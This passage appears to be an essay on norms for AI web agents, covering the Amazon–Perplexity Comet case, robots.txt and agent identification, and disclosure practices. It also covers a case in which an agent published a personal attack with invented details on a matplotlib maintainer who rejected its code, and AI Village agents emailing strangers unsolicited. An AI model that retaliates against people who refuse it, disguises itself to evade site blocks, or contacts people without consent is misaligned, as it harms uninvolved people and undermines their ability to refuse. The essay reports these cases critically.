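On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Constantin reported that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If those servers did contact Amazon directly, the court's reasoning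 might no longer protect Perplexity.

The ruling may still leave users at legal risk. According to a footnote, Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service, and if the user is the one accessing the site, she may also be the one breaking those terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments alongside McCarthy's article that people could face serious legal exposure if they don't check their permission to visit every service they use. He also thinks courts may look more closely at what an agent's provider does to help. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands it, the company relayed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks.

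### Whether a site may refuse

The court decided who counts as accessing a computer under two anti-hacking laws, but an agent's maker still has to decide whether to identify the agent and whether to accept a refusal.

An agent working for a user should tell a site whom to contact about it, even if the user has every right to visit, so that a shop can reach someone when a faulty agent orders the same item 40 times.

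However, a label also makes an agent easier to block. OpenAI identifies the program that fetches live pages for ChatGPT's users, and Amazon blocks it by name, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). That block takes a single line in robots.txt. In September 2026, Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, which Amazon said did not identify itself. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that robots.txt could not block Muse because Muse had no user-agent name to list. Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and, after Meta declined, showed Muse's users a pop-up about Amazon's terms.

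Perplexity's side can fairly argue that honouring every block would let a dominant shop shut out competing assistants. But agents that disguise themselves also prevent a volunteer who runs a small forum, and can't afford more traffic, from refusing them. Courts and competition authorities can deal with Amazon if it abuses its power, while the volunteer can do little about a visitor she can't recognize. An agent should therefore stop when a site clearly refuses it, and tell the user, who can usually visit the site herself. Most people would lose a few minutes. This could shut out someone whose disability prevents her from using the site without an agent, so sites should make an exception for her.

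### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined public documentation for 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The table shows how many fit each description.

| What the documentation shows | Agents |
|---|---|
| No sign that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
| Published, stable user-agent strings and address ranges that sites can check | 7 |
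| A user-agent string like Chrome's, sent from home or local addresses | 6 |
| A statement that the developer's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

ChatGPT Agent was the agent that signed its requests. At the other extreme, Browser Use's makers advertised that their agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

The six statements about robots.txt are weaker than they appear because they cover crawlers, not agents working for users. Staufer and colleagues found that agents working for users often ignore the file. Business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

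These figures describe what companies publish, since Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. Some of the 21 agents may disclose what they are even though their developers haven't documented it. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The index also predates Muse, and developers may have changed their practices during 2026. Still, at the end of 2025, a restaurant owner usually couldn't find out how a particular agent would behave on her site.

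### Load from many polite users

One user's agent seldom sends enough traffic to strain a site, but thousands of users may want the same thing at once. Suppose a popular restaurant releases its Friday tables at noon, and 5,000 people each tell an agent to check for a table every minute. Together, the agents send the site about 83 requests a second.

No user can see this total, so the duty to limit it falls on the deployer, the company that runs the agents. The deployer could check the site once a minute for everyone and share the result, replacing 5,000 requests with one. Comet sends requests from users' own computers, but its agent waits for instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could space out the instructions.

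A site can't easily block large numbers of users' agents by IP address, since each request may come from a different home. This is another reason for agents to carry a label.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. Like many open-source projects, it was receiving more AI-written code than its volunteers could comfortably review, so it began requiring that a human be involved in any new code and show that they understood it. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under this policy.

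The agent responded by publishing a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh described the attack on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. Its post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed "Fight back" among its lessons from the episode.

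Shambaugh could handle the insult, but he worried about who might read it later. A human employer who found the post would probably ask him about it. An AI screening job applications might simply report that he was prejudiced. He also saw the attack as the agent's attempt to bully its way into widely used software, which might succeed against a maintainer with something to hide.

By research norms, this is a failure to honour an opt-out. The project's policy barred unsupervised agents, and Shambaugh repeated the refusal when he closed the submission. Knowing that MJ Rathbun was an AI didn't help him, because he didn't know who ran it and had nobody to ask to take the post down. He thought that probably no human had told the agent to write the post, because people often start such agents and leave them alone for a week.

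The person who ran the agent later came forward. Their responsibility depends partly on their instructions. Someone who tells an agent to fight back when people reject its work shares direct responsibility for the attack. Someone who gives no such order but lets the agent publish unsupervised is careless. Neither can blame the agent, because either could have required it to get approval before publishing anything about a named person.

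### Thank-you notes from the AI Village

The non-profit Sage, which runs the AI Village, set up the project's agents and also wanted to learn from them. It started the project in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. The public can watch what the agents do. On 25 December, their goal was to do random acts of kindness.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's records to reconstruct what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 set out to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. It found an email address for him by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then sent him six paragraphs of praise. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

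The email met several research norms. It named the model and the project, gave a web address, warned Pike that it came from an AI whose conversations appear online, and took only a minute to read. But Pike had not agreed to hear from the project, and people value a thank-you note mainly because somebody took the trouble to send it. Measurement researchers would probably find no tangible harm in the email, so their definition of harm is too narrow for an agent that writes to people.

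The project is both an experiment and a public deployment, but neither purpose justifies the email to Pike. The experiment could have used volunteers who had signed up to receive messages from agents, and the email served no user, since nobody had asked the agents to thank Pike. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, explained that the agents have email accounts because the organizers want to see how well they do real tasks, such as running a shop. That is a good reason to let an agent write to its own customers and suppliers, but not to Pike.

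The organizers also had an earlier warning. In November they had reported that four Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks, and that most of the emails contained errors. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails presumably reached no one.

After the complaints in December, the organizers told the agents, in their prompt and in separate messages, not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith acknowledged that they should probably have done so sooner. According to the AI Village's own summary, quoted by It's FOSS in *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents later built a prototype platform for people who opt in.

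Willison first thought it would be better to take away the agents' email accounts. He then realized that the agents would still need the instruction, because they could open new accounts through a browser. But agents can lose track of instructions during long tasks, so the organizers should also add a technical limit, such as holding each message to a new recipient until a person approves it.

Willison also noticed people blaming Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". A message from an agent should be signed with the name of whoever is running it.

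### Who owes what

A user's agent involves at least three parties, and each can do things the others can't.

| Norm | User | Deployer | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Asks only for what she could fairly do in person | Requires approval before the agent writes to strangers | Trains the model to leave uninvolved people alone |
| Opt-out | Accepts a refusal | Keeps refusals on one list for all its users | Trains the model to stop when refused |
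| Load | Cancels searches she no longer needs | Limits total traffic to each site | Trains the model not to retry endlessly |
| Identification | Gives her own name where a customer would | Labels requests and answers the contact address | Helps investigators trace an unlabelled agent |
| Repair | Corrects mistakes in her own orders | Stops the agent, keeps logs and notifies those harmed | Fixes the model and warns other deployers |

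The deployer has the most duties because it sees what all its users' agents are doing and can stop them. But a user who tells an agent to get a restaurant table "whatever it takes" can't complain if the agent lies to the host.

The deployer shouldn't apply every refusal to every user. If Pike objects to unsolicited praise from one person's agent, the deployer should stop its other users' agents from sending him any. But it shouldn't prevent an old friend from using an agent to arrange lunch with him.

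In the matplotlib case, the user and the deployer were probably the same person. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer takes on both sets of duties, usually without staff or a gateway. Shambaugh points out that no central company can shut such agents down. Some use models that run on a developer's servers, so the developer could close the account, but others use models that anyone can download. For these, the makers of the agent software can do the most good by choosing careful defaults. They could make every agent ask the user before publishing or emailing anything, and let users turn this off for contacts they know.

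Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect how the model behaves. A hotel that sets up an agent to email suppliers should therefore tell those suppliers they are dealing with an AI, and the platform should turn that disclosure on by default.

Repairing an agent's mistakes depends on everyone involved sharing what they know. If an agent books a restaurant for the wrong Friday, the user can call to apologize, but only the deployer can find out how many other restaurants are holding tables that no one will use.
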